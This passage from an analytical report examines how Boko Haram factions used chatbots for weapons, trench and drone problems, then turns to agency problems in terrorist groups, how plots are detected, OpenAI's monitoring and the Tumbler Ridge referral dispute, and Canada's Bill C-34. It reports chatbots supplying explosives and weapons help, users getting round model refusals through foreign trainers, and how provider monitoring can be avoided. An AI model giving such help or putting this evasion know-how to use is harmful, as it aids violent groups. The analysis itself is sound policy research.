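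Part of the story has some outside support. The AI Incident Database tentatively matches the later attack to an assault on the town of Kukawa on 25 November 2024. A Nigerian news report from the time describes motorcycles crossing trenches there, but it does not mention AI.

Fighters also died experimenting with explosives after following a chatbot's instructions. Juelich could not establish whether the information was wrong or the men had followed it incorrectly. The deaths are in tension with the most quoted line in her study, a commander's remark that "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Other members told her they had learned not to take answers at face value.

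### How much the interviews can show

The study's evidence about what AI contributed comes entirely from people's memories, in some cases a year or two after the events. The 57 interviews were with 27 people, about two each. Repeat interviews allow a researcher to check and deepen accounts, but they do not add independent witnesses. Former members may also exaggerate how advanced their group was, or play down their own part. The two factions are rivals and learned from different trainers, so their broad agreement that AI was in regular use carries some weight. So does the opinion of Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, who told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to show.

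The study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities or claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. Juelich acknowledges that many other things were changing at the same time. The Jamestown Foundation's *ISWAP Raids in Northeastern Nigeria Upset Regional Status Quo* describes the group's motorcycle assaults and combat drones as following the example of jihadists in the Sahel, the region to the north-west. *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*, from ISS, an African research institute, links the more than 200 attacks that ISWAP carried out after the start of 2025 to better spying. AI may still have helped, but these explanations leave less of the change to attribute to it. People may also give AI too much credit because its help came last. ISWAP's drone programme had already drawn on years of experiments and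 foreign advice when a chatbot answered the remaining questions.

The study also does not test the latest safeguards. AI companies replied that their safeguards had improved since the period it covers. Juelich accepts that some have, but argues that users can still defeat the protections on current models and that weak safeguards at one company undermine strong ones at another. ASIS International reports that in tests by Tech Against Terrorism, models refused only 57 percent of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. Chatbots may therefore still provide some, but not all, of what the interviewees got from them in 2024.

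Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, gave a fair assessment of this kind of evidence in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026): "Sitting alone, it's not perfect". She thinks it becomes much more valuable when combined with what companies and intelligence agencies know.

### Which sceptical claims survive

Boko Haram does not fit the claim that militants were slow to take up AI. If the interviews are even roughly right, foreign operatives had already spent about two years training its commanders to use AI when the GNET article found little sophistication in Africa. The group also had an operational need for AI, contrary to Hegghammer's suggestion about jihadists. It asked a chatbot for help with problems involving weapons, trenches and drones.

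These observers missed it mainly because they were looking at what groups do online. Juelich makes this point about the whole field, noting that researchers can see propaganda but not a commander's question about a captured gun. The sceptics had noticed something similar, citing a systematic review that found 28 studies of AI and terrorism, only one of which dealt, in passing, with what terrorists gain from easier access to information. With so little research, the lack of evidence for operational use was only weak evidence that it wasn't happening.

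Low national internet access also constrains a group less than it seemed to, because the group needs only a few connected people. According to ADF Magazine, ISWAP's foreign trainers brought encrypted connections along with the laptops. Poor access would still hamper a group without such outside help.

Much of the sceptics' case still holds. Their criteria fit the evidence from Nigeria quite well, since Boko Haram chose cheap, versatile commercial products that were easy to get. Byman and Subrahmanian also expected groups to rely on commercial models rather than build their own, in their CSIS report. The interviews describe no new form of terrorism. Klein, who takes operational use seriously, calls AI a "force multiplier" for abilities that groups already have, according to Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026). The evidence also doesn't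 contradict the warnings about speculative catastrophes, because Boko Haram used AI for conventional fighting.

The remaining dispute is partly over what counts as a new capability. Sceptics ask whether AI changes the nature of terrorism. Juelich thinks this test is too demanding and asks instead whether a group can do something it could not do before. Juelich's test is better for judging a bottleneck, because a group's enemies have to deal with what it can do, even if the same capability is common elsewhere. The drones count as a new capability by this test, though how much AI contributed to it remains uncertain.

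The size of the gain is also uncertain. In the discussion with Byman and Juelich, Tricia Bacon, who studies al-Shabaab and the Islamic State's Afghan branch, put it at 5 or 10 percent in different areas, perhaps 20, and only for some organizations. This is an expert's impression rather than a measurement. But even small gains multiply across successive stages. If AI raised the chance of success at each of four stages by 10 percent, the overall chance would rise by 46 percent. Gains of 5 percent per stage would raise it by 22 percent, and gains of 20 percent would slightly more than double it. This arithmetic is the best argument for taking seriously what Juelich calls "compounding efficiency gains", but it assumes that AI helps at every stage, which nobody has shown.

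Boko Haram may also be unusual. Bacon found that al-Shabaab in Somalia is behind it in adopting AI, for two reasons. An intense American air campaign has made the group restrict its use of phones and the internet, and it is already learning from the Houthis in Yemen how to use drones. Members who trained in Yemen are now training others, and Bacon thinks that any organization would struggle to absorb two new technologies at once. Broekaert and Clarke note that analysts usually think pressure makes terrorists innovate. Pressure has so far had the opposite effect in Somalia, though Bacon allows that it may still push al-Shabaab towards AI.

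### From an insurgent army to a small cell

Besides chatbots, Boko Haram had camps to practise in, captured weapons to practise on, foreign trainers, and bomb-makers who could recognize a bad answer. It could also lose eighteen men in an exercise and still attack. A cell of four that tried to learn the same way would probably die or be arrested before learning anything.

But a small cell has more to gain from advice, because it usually has nobody to ask. In a simple model, a group's chance of getting a weapon to work is its chance of knowing what to do multiplied by its chance of managing to do it.

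| | Knowing, before and with AI | Doing | Success, before and with AI | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurgent army | 0.7 to 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 1.4 times |
| Small cell | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 4.5 times |

In this example the cell's chances improve far more in proportion, but it still fails nine times out of ten. This would reconcile the common view that AI helps small actors most with Kenney's point that instructions are not enough. If chatbots could also raise the chance of carrying out the instructions, for instance by correcting a user's successive mistakes, the cell's chance of success would rise much faster. Hadley's comparison of a chatbot to a coach implies that they can. The interviews support this only weakly, because the people who benefited were already practising, often with human teachers as well.

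In September 2025, Wells reviewed the direct evidence about individuals and found only three publicly known cases of AI supporting offline violence, in Las Vegas, New York and the Finnish town of Pirkkala. None of them seemed to involve an ability that would have been hard to get another way, and it was unclear whether at least two of them counted as terrorism. These cases have the opposite bias to the studies of organized groups. Police and prosecutors can find an individual's chat logs, so researchers are less likely to miss operational use by a lone attacker than in a camp in Nigeria.

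AI might help a small cell avoid detection, a benefit that an army hardly needs. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes two ways in which future AI systems could make bomb plots more dangerous. They could give plotters better technical help than is available elsewhere, or make plotters harder to detect, partly by reducing their need to contact other people for support. Small cells usually give themselves away by talking to people, so a chatbot that replaced some of those conversations could help a cell even if its advice was worse than a human adviser's.

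Boko Haram and al-Shabaab are mature organizations that fitted AI into their existing ways of working. A group founded today could rely on AI from the beginning, and Bacon asks whether it would develop faster, but she does not know. It would start without the veterans who, in Nigeria, asked the AI questions and judged its answers.

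## Keeping control of members

Skilled members are useful to a group's leaders only if they do what the leaders want. Leaders who cannot watch their members closely have difficulty ensuring this, which social scientists call an agency problem. In the late 1990s, for example, al-Qaeda's military commander wrote a letter reprimanding an explosives expert who had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip to Egypt, booked tickets for 40,000 and kept the rest. In the letter, which Shapiro and Siegel (2012) quote in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, the commander also complained that the man never gave the accountant a voucher.

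### The terrorist's dilemma

In *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013), Jacob Shapiro argues that every covert group has to trade control over its members against secrecy. In his account, leaders cannot plan every attack, raise all the money and find all the recruits themselves, so they delegate these jobs to people whose goals differ somewhat from their own.

Shapiro's *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (2008) explains why the differences are so common. People who are good at violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful. The Provisional IRA's combat units repeatedly pushed for attacks when the organization as a whole wanted fewer. Members in hiding also know less than their leaders about the political situation, and isolation can lead them to value action for its own sake. Other members want to enrich themselves.

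Leaders respond by giving instructions, demanding reports, keeping accounts and punishing disobedience. Punishment is harder for them than for a company, which can take a dishonest supplier to court. David Ervine, a former bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a Protestant paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that the group's leaders had left "very heinous and counterproductive activities" unpunished in the late 1980s because punishing them would have turned the rank and file against the leadership. Shapiro, who repeats this account in *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (2013), warns that it is self-interested.

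Leaders use orders, reports and receipts to control members, but the state can intercept or seize them. In November 1986 French police found a large cache of documents belonging to ETA, the Basque separatist group, in a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used it to carry out a series of damaging raids. The next year they arrested one of ETA's top leaders, who was carrying a chart of the group's structure. A group that communicates and records less is safer, but its leaders have less say over whom members attack and how they spend the group's money.

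Marone (2014), reviewing Shapiro's book, lists four factors that determine how bad the trade-off is for a group: how much members' wishes differ from their leaders', how selective the violence has to be, how unsure members are about which attacks help the cause, and how much pressure the government puts on the group.

Shapiro and Siegel argue that ETA's leaders kept carrying charts because they needed a record of what each member had done. Luck plays a large part in any attack, so a single failure does not show whether the person in charge was dishonest or unlucky. A record of several operations is better evidence, and it survives if the leader who kept it is killed.

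In their mathematical model, a leader can give each attack to one of two middlemen. Either may pocket part of the budget, but one cares more about the attack succeeding. If candidates were unlimited, the leader would never again use anyone who failed. With only two, the leader needs to keep the more committed one, but can punish a failure by using the other for a while. The threat makes the more committed middleman steal less, provided both sides remember who did what. This would explain why groups keep records and why they keep members they know to be unreliable.

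To find out how common these problems are, Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by participants in terrorist groups. Of these, 57 described serious agency problems, and 25 described monitoring that put the group's security at risk. Shapiro and Siegel think these figures are too low, because authors who are proud of their past play down quarrels and few readers want to hear about paperwork. Only eight of the memoirs came from jihadist groups, so the evidence on those groups comes mainly from captured documents.

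### Al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Provisional IRA

The best known of these documents come from an October 2007 raid near Sinjar, close to Iraq's border with Syria. They belonged to the Islamic State of Iraq, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq. Shapiro and Siegel studied 109 of them. Anyone who received money had to sign for it, then sign again to show how they had spent it. Registers listed fighters by name, with the date each arrived and, for those who left, the reason and who had given permission.

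The leaders knew this was dangerous. In one memo, they told local commanders to send in all their information every week on a memory stick and, because of the risk, to keep none of it. Yet the paperwork became more detailed. A financial report from late 2006 covered about two months and grouped spending under broad headings, while one from early 2007 covered fifteen days and listed every payment. Shapiro and Siegel think the leaders accepted the risk because they were losing local support over looting and excessive killing, and needed to stop both and be seen doing so. The documents are not a random sample and may come from an unusually bureaucratic part of the group.

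The group's enemies later used these records. *Accounting for terrorism* (The Monkey Cage, 2008) recounts how the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point analysed and released more than 600 captured personnel files on foreigners who had joined al-Qaeda in Iraq.

The Provisional IRA fits the theory less well. As Shapiro would expect, Gerry Bradley, one of its commanders in Belfast, required daily reports on planned operations in 1973 so that units would not get in each other's way. But between 1976 and 1979 the organization divided its fighters into cells, set up an internal security squad and trained members to withstand interrogation. By Shapiro's own account, it became more secure and more efficient "without a huge drop in control".

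This is Marone's main criticism. Shapiro answers that the IRA had introduced "new organizational technology" and that such innovations are rare in terrorism. Marone asks what counts as such a technology, whether it is in fact rare, and whether the trade-off between security and control is therefore less rigid than the book suggests. If better methods of organizing can improve both, AI might conceivably do the same, depending on how much of the agency problem comes from missing information.

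### Missing information and conflicting interests

Shapiro's 2008 paper separates the two in a simple model. A leader knows which target would best serve the group politically, but the member who will attack does not, and telling the member raises the risk of detection. The member would also rather attack a target at a distance *d* from the leader's ideal.

Suppose the leader's loss is the square of the distance between the actual target and the leader's ideal one, and *d* is the gap between the member's preferred target and the leader's. A member who hears nothing has to guess, so the expected loss is the variance of the ideal target plus *d*². A member who knows everything the leader knows still misses by *d*, so the loss falls only to *d*². If the variance is 9 and *d* is 2, full information cuts the loss from 13 to 4, a reduction of more than two-thirds. If *d* is 5, it cuts the loss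 from 34 to 25, about a quarter. Information therefore removes a larger share of the loss in groups whose members already agree with their leaders. Members who disagree also have reason to doubt what leaders tell them, which reduces the absolute gain from information as well.

Two disputes in Jemaah Islamiyah, a jihadist group in South-East Asia, show the difference. In 1999 its leader ordered members to join the communal fighting in Ambon, Indonesia. They held back for months because they thought the conflict was about migration and politics rather than religion. New facts or a good argument might have changed their minds. In early 2004 Noordin Top, who led a breakaway faction, asked a mid-level leader in the group's main military wing for men, money and explosives. The man understood what Noordin wanted but did not want it himself, and he refused, saying "I have a different understanding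 of jihad than he does."

Chatbots are good at explaining widely known things, such as how a machine works. In an agency problem, the missing information is mostly private, such as what the leaders think the political situation requires or how a member spent the money. A chatbot has this information only if someone supplies it, and the person who could supply it may have a reason to lie. Advice also doesn't give a member who wants revenge or a bigger share of the budget a reason to share the leaders' goals. AI should therefore help much less with control than with technical problems. This is a deduction from the theory, since nobody has measured AI's effect on discipline in an armed group.

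### Boko Haram's AI units

The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from Antonia Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram members, which also described the motorcycle exercise. The former members said that AI units in both factions worked behind the front line, where they trained commanders and turned the systems' output into advice for the chain of command. The units also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Juelich told AFP that the factions had "institutionalised" the technology and that its use went beyond a few commanders who had discovered chatbots, eNCA reported.

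Ordinary fighters generally could not use the AI tools. They sent questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who consulted the AI and sent back an answer, according to HSToday. Small Wars Journal reports that leaders limited access to certain ranks so they could retain oversight.

Some of this looks like stronger central control. The access rules prevent a fighter from getting expert advice from a chatbot on his own phone without his commander knowing. Commanders may also learn what their units are struggling with from the questions sent up to them. The group also used AI to review failed attacks, which could help with the central problem in Shapiro and Siegel's theory, that leaders cannot tell bad luck from bad conduct. However, these reviews depend on survivors giving an honest account of the attack.

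But the interviewees described leaders controlling AI, not using it to control fighters. The published accounts do not mention anyone using it to check on members, settle disputes or decide whom to punish. People still do that work, including the *hisbah*, a police service in both factions whose main job, according to ISS, is to keep order within the group. Loyalty at the top has also been a problem for years. Mapping Militants, a research project that profiles armed groups, records a series of internal coups against the movement's leaders, which better answers about captured weapons would not have prevented.

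The units also make the factions dependent on a few people. Commanders who cannot use the tools have to trust the operators' account of the AI's advice. In Shapiro's terms, the operators are agents who know more than their principals, which is how agency problems begin. The factions seem to have dealt with this by picking people they already trusted, since CounterVortex reports that the staff came from senior operational and technical roles. That limits how many operators they can appoint and takes experienced people away from other work.

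They also depended on outsiders. ASIS International reports that ISWAP's foreign trainers supplied its paid subscriptions, and that some users went back to the trainers when a model refused to answer. HSToday argues that with staff, devices, payments and rules in place, the capability is more durable than any one member's knowledge. That is plausible if a unit loses one operator, but whether it could survive losing several at once, or losing its contacts abroad, is unknown.

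On balance, the accounts suggest that leaders kept control of a new source of expertise and accepted that this made them somewhat dependent on specialists. Boko Haram could do this partly because it has camps and territory. According to a review summarized in Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015), Shapiro treats al-Qaeda in Afghanistan before the 11 September 2001 attacks as an exception for a similar reason: it had a degree of security that such groups can no longer count on. A network hiding in a European city would run a much greater risk by sending every question through a central office.

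### Whether AI makes smaller groups viable

A group could avoid much of the agency problem by having fewer members. Brian Fishman, writing on the security website War on the Rocks in March 2026, expects AI, together with advances in robotics, sensors and energy, to let "ever-smaller groups of people" use violence effectively and from a distance. In their report for CSIS, Byman and Subrahmanian expect smaller groups to benefit most from AI.

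A smaller group may be easier to control. If each member has a 95 percent chance of doing what the leader wants, the chance that all of them do is 36 percent in a group of twenty and 81 percent in a group of four. Small groups still have agency problems, though. The Movement of 2 June, a small left-wing group in West Germany, robbed a series of banks in 1975 and then split in two over how to spend the money. Shapiro and Siegel's model also implies that discipline is harder when there are few people to choose from, because the leader cannot credibly threaten to replace a bad member.

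The idea that AI can replace an organization is still a forecast. Juelich's interviewees described a large insurgency adding specialist teams to its existing staff, and the three cases Wells reviewed were attacks by individuals. Neither set of cases includes a small group using AI to do what previously took a large one. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests a related possibility, as part of a hypothesis to examine, that AI could help scattered militants coordinate and would be most valuable where conflict has left armed groups fragmented.

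Members raise money, know people in other towns and carry on when the leaders are dead or in prison, so software that could do their other work would not fully replace them. The RAND data on how groups end showed that small groups rarely win. Shapiro argues in *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* that large plots and long campaigns take too much coordination to run without detailed communication and written records. AI might reduce the number of people involved in a single attack, but a campaign also needs people willing to replace those who are killed or caught.

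Needing fewer people could make a group more dangerous in another way. Groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, resources and legitimacy, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that this discourages indiscriminate killing. A handful of people who didn't need that support would have less reason to hold back. However, the Libertarian Institute's *Resistance Is Futile* argues that extremist groups in Western countries survive because they kill relatively few people and never get the authorities' full attention. If so, a tiny group that became much deadlier would lose its main protection and might not last long.

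The Islamic State of Iraq built an administration between 2006 and 2008 that produced the files captured near Sinjar. According to Shapiro, in Princeton Alumni Weekly, this administration later gave the group an early advantage over other rebels when it moved forces into Syria in 2013.

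## Informants, surveillance and the records AI leaves

The group's enemies got the Sinjar files only after a raid. In countries with capable police, most plots are discovered much earlier, usually because someone near the plotters notices something and reports it.

### How plots come to light

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009 to find the first clue that exposed each one. In more than 80 percent of the foiled plots, that clue came from police officers or the public. Tips from the public and informants stopped about 40 percent. Police discovered nearly one in five while investigating what appeared to be an ordinary crime. The study used open sources, so it may understate the role of intelligence agencies, as The American Prospect's *Stopping domestic terror* points out.

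Tips matter even more when the plots include attacks without a political motive. A RAND study of 640 plots between 1995 and 2020 that each endangered at least four people in a public place found that more than half ended before anyone got hurt. Tips from the public stopped two-thirds of those. Irving, who describes the study for RAND, gives the example of a woman who found her grandson's written plans for an attack and called for help. Earlier research found that people in her position are much more likely to talk to the person themselves or do nothing than to call for help.

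Dahl found that the precise information that stops plots comes most often from this kind of local work by domestic police and security services, though espionage abroad gets more attention. Attempts to acquire weapons exposed few of the plots in START's data, perhaps because the police had usually found the plotters before they got that far. Governments still watch some sales closely. After the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, Britain placed new obligations on sellers of poisons and of chemicals that can be used in explosives, according to *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* by Hall (2025), the country's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation.

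Every helper might talk, be an informant or otherwise attract attention. Suppose each member of a plot has a 10 percent chance of leading the police to it. With four members, the chance that at least one does so is 34 percent, and with eight it is 57 percent. The number of relationships grows faster, from six among four members to 28 among eight. Real risks are not independent, since brothers may protect each other and one careless member can expose everybody, but adding members clearly raises the risk. In the plots that Strom and colleagues studied, people acting alone reached the point of attack nearly twice as often as groups did.

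### What a chatbot replaces and what it records

A chatbot can replace some of the conversations that give small cells away, but only those with people the plotter would have asked for help. The grandmother in Irving's example was not helping her grandson, and relatives, classmates and neighbours like her will still notice things whatever software a plotter uses.

A chatbot that runs on a company's servers also creates a record. The company can keep the conversation, search it for signs of misuse, close the account and tell the police. A cell that uses the chatbot instead of consulting an outside expert avoids the risk that the expert might report it, but takes on the risk that the company might. For a lone actor who would otherwise have confided in nobody, the chatbot only adds a risk of being reported. A model run on private hardware leaves no record with a provider.

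Police can obtain chat records by requesting them, or the company can volunteer them. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI (2026) discloses user data to governments only through valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 government requests for account content, but only one of the ten emergency requests. In the first half of 2026, content requests rose to 146 and emergency requests to 28, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The increase shows how fast chat records are becoming ordinary evidence, but the totals cover crimes of every kind and do not measure how often terrorism is involved.

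In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency filed a charge sheet over a bombing in Delhi the previous November. Byman and Subrahmanian note in their CSIS report that it reportedly cites the principal accused, a man linked to al-Qaeda's branch in the region, as having used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about making explosive devices. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, add attacks in Florida and in Pirkkala, Finland, where there are also indications that the attackers used AI to plan. Such evidence helps a prosecutor, but it prevents an attack only if somebody sees it in time and acts on it.

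### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attack was a school shooting by one person, not an extremist group, but a company would use much the same system to look for either.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed that the system had flagged the attacker eight months earlier. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister. OpenAI's software flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After the attacker's name became public, the company discovered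 that the same person had used a second account and gave that account to the police.

British Columbia gives a different account of part of these events. On 21 September 2026, the province and a school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California. They allege that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders declined. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against the company in that court and stresses that no court has tested any of the claims. OpenAI has not yet answered the claims on their merits and says British Columbia is the proper place to do so.

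The chat logs would probably settle much of the dispute, but the attorney general says OpenAI has refused to give them to the provincial government (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company is also asking a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the case (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

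In either version of events, the software identified the right person, and the failure came later, when OpenAI decided how to respond. OpenAI closed the account, which ended its ability to monitor that account, but didn't tell anyone who could visit the user or speak to the family. The user's second account suggests that the ban didn't stop them from using ChatGPT. It is much less certain that a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police would have received a report about conversations that, if OpenAI is right, contained no imminent plan, and would have had to decide what they could lawfully do.

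### What changed afterwards

Before the shooting, OpenAI had said that its human reviewers could report a user to the police if the user posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. According to O'Leary's letter, the company had since loosened its criteria for referral, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds its software uses.

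The basic test for notifying the police has changed less than this suggests. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, OpenAI still says that it notifies them when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. The evidence that reviewers will accept as meeting the test has changed, and outsiders cannot easily check how reviewers apply the test.

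These promises bind only OpenAI. Bill C-34, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2026, would also cover rival chatbots such as Grok and Gemini. The current text would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Each company would also have to tell a new regulator its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, how many times it had done so, and the circumstances each time.

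Because of the words "if any", the provisions on chatbots require companies to disclose their policy on calling the police but not to have one. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In late November, Parliament had still not passed the bill, and experts, including a pediatrician, were urging it to hurry, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

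The California lawsuits may do more than the bill to change when companies call the police. The province's main claim rests on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist may have a duty to protect a person whom a patient threatens. No court has extended that duty to an AI company. A therapist knows a few dozen patients well, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom it knows only through what they type. If the courts do extend the duty, not reporting a doubtful case would become a costly legal risk for every company with a chatbot.

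### What companies disclose about extremists

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they find, but these reports do little to show how often violent extremists use their products. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began public threat reporting in 2024, and its main examples are linked to states or scams. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include a fake dating agency run from Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) highlights accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. None of these prominent cases involves a group preparing violence.

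The reports do not show that such groups are rare among users, because they cover only investigations that a company has chosen to publish, and a network that produces thousands of messages for strangers is easier to find and describe than a few people asking technical questions. The detailed public account of Boko Haram's use of chatbots came from Antonia Juelich's interviews with former members.

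OpenAI's transparency page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, but it doesn't show how many users the company reported to the police over threats of violence or how many accounts it banned for links to terrorism. Bill C-34 would require companies to give the Canadian regulator the figure for police reports, which would be a real improvement on what anyone outside the companies knows now.

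### The state's own use of AI

Intelligence agencies and the police can also use AI. Byman and Subrahmanian report that systems can now transcribe phone calls, translate the transcripts and use them to produce a threat score. Other systems can follow vehicles in drone and satellite images, look for unusual purchases or travel, and connect records held in different databases. Translation may be among the most useful applications, since it lets investigators search material in languages they cannot read.

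Some of the gains don't require very advanced technology. In 2011, Strom and colleagues recommended automated searches of emergency-call records because the existing process relied on an officer noticing that a call might concern terrorism. The amount of material has grown since then. Hall writes that phones and computers now store so much that the British government should consider whether the time needed to examine them can justify ever longer detentions at the border. Software that sorted the contents faster would help, though Hall doesn't propose it.

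Searching a suspect's possessions is much easier than finding a suspect in the whole population because of the base rate, the share of people in a group who are planning an attack. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its extremely accurate detection software flags 99 percent of the planners and 0.1 percent of everyone else. Human reviewers then read every flagged account and forward 90 percent of the planners and 1 percent of the others.

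| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Share who are planning one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the software | 99 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Reported to the police | 89 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |

The software wrongly flags only one innocent user in a thousand, but about 999 of every 1,000 people it flags are innocent because innocent users vastly outnumber planners. A perfect detection rate would raise the number of planners flagged from 99 to 100. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would remove about 90,000 innocent people from the list.

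Human review makes the list manageable. At ten minutes an account, it would take about ten people working for a year, which a large company can easily afford. But the police would still receive eleven reports about harmless people for every report about a real threat, and the assumed error rates are lower than real software is likely to achieve on a question as difficult as intent. Lowering the threshold to catch more cases like Tumbler Ridge would add false alarms at both stages.

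If investigators used the same software on 1,000 people already under suspicion, of whom 100 were planning an attack, it would flag 99 planners and about one innocent person. A tip from a relative is so valuable for the same reason. The relative knows the person, has usually seen something specific, and rarely has cause to call the police.

Predicting who will turn violent years from now is harder than recognising a plan that someone has written down. Vetting a young teenager who might become a jihadist more than 12 years later would take "the bureaucratic equivalent of divine foresight", according to RAND (2017). Motives can be unclear even after an attack. Hall notes that British police took two years to conclude that the man who attacked Liverpool Women's Hospital in 2021 had most likely acted over his asylum claim. Hall also expects questions about police use of AI to infer people's emotions,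 which would be an even less direct guide to their intentions.

### Privacy and the police

Civil libertarians object that a system able to find a few dangerous conversations has to read all the others. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal group, makes this case in Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions*. Neilson expects people to stop asking chatbots about terrorism, extremist ideas or their own mental health if they think the police might see the questions. He also expects companies facing fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue to report doubtful cases to protect themselves, which would give the police private conversations they would normally need a judge's permission to obtain.

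The bill would have the chatbot direct the user to a crisis service, but it does not tell the company to pass the conversation on. Neilson misreads it in saying that companies would have to refer conversations to crisis services, which might include the police. OpenAI already scans conversations without any such law. It says that its reviewers have limited access to user data and that people can appeal bans. Disclosure rules would at least let a regulator see how often companies go to the police.

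The government answers that rights can have reasonable limits. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages. A law that authorises a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. That standard is easier to apply to a police request for one suspect's messages than to a company that scans every user's messages and volunteers a few to police.

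Neilson's point about incentives is stronger, and the lawsuits add to it. A company that could be liable for every attack it failed to report, but faces no penalty for reporting an innocent person, would have good reason to report too many people. The base-rate example suggests that this would also be bad for the police, since each pointless report takes up time they could spend on a real one.

Byman and Subrahmanian want independent audits, judicial review and open rules for the state's own systems, partly because officials may defer to a computer's score even when the evidence behind it is weak. They think the misuse of AI in the name of counterterrorism may be one of the greatest long-term dangers. Restraint also has practical value. Strom and colleagues warn that racial, religious or ideological profiling damages trust among the people closest to radical movements, whose tips stop plots.

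## Competence with conventional weapons

Figures for how often attacks fail through incompetence are based on the minority of plots that were attempted, and they vary considerably depending on which plots researchers count.

### How often attacks fail

In START's data on jihadist plots in the United States, roughly three in ten undisrupted plots went wrong because of the plotters' own actions. That figure is based on only 22 plots, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one in six to about one in two.

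The European figures look quite different. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports that ten EU countries recorded 45 terrorist attacks in 2025. About half were foiled or failed, and the rest killed six people. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* breaks the total down by ideology. Jihadists completed nine of their 24 attacks and the authorities foiled the other 15. Right-wing extremists completed one of five and the authorities foiled the other four, so neither category includes any failed attacks.

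Incompetence among European attackers probably shows up more in low death tolls than in the number of failed attacks. Jihadist attacks killed five people and injured 81 that year, which is roughly one death for every two of the nine completed attacks. Someone who wounds two strangers before passers-by overpower him has completed an attack, even if he intended to do much more, so the number of completed attacks doesn't show that attackers had become competent.

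Five right-wing attacks are too few to give a failure rate, and separate rates for far-right plots are scarce. Many countries also prosecute far-right violence as hate crime or ordinary murder, which keeps it out of terrorism statistics. The same problem affects what European officials call nihilistic violent extremism, in which young people commit violence for excitement or for status in online communities. Cook reports that Europol keeps no figures on it, because definitions differ and some of the acts count as ordinary crime. About a third of the 486 people arrested on suspicion of terrorism in the EU in 2025 were under 18, an age at which few people have handled a weapon or planned anything complicated.

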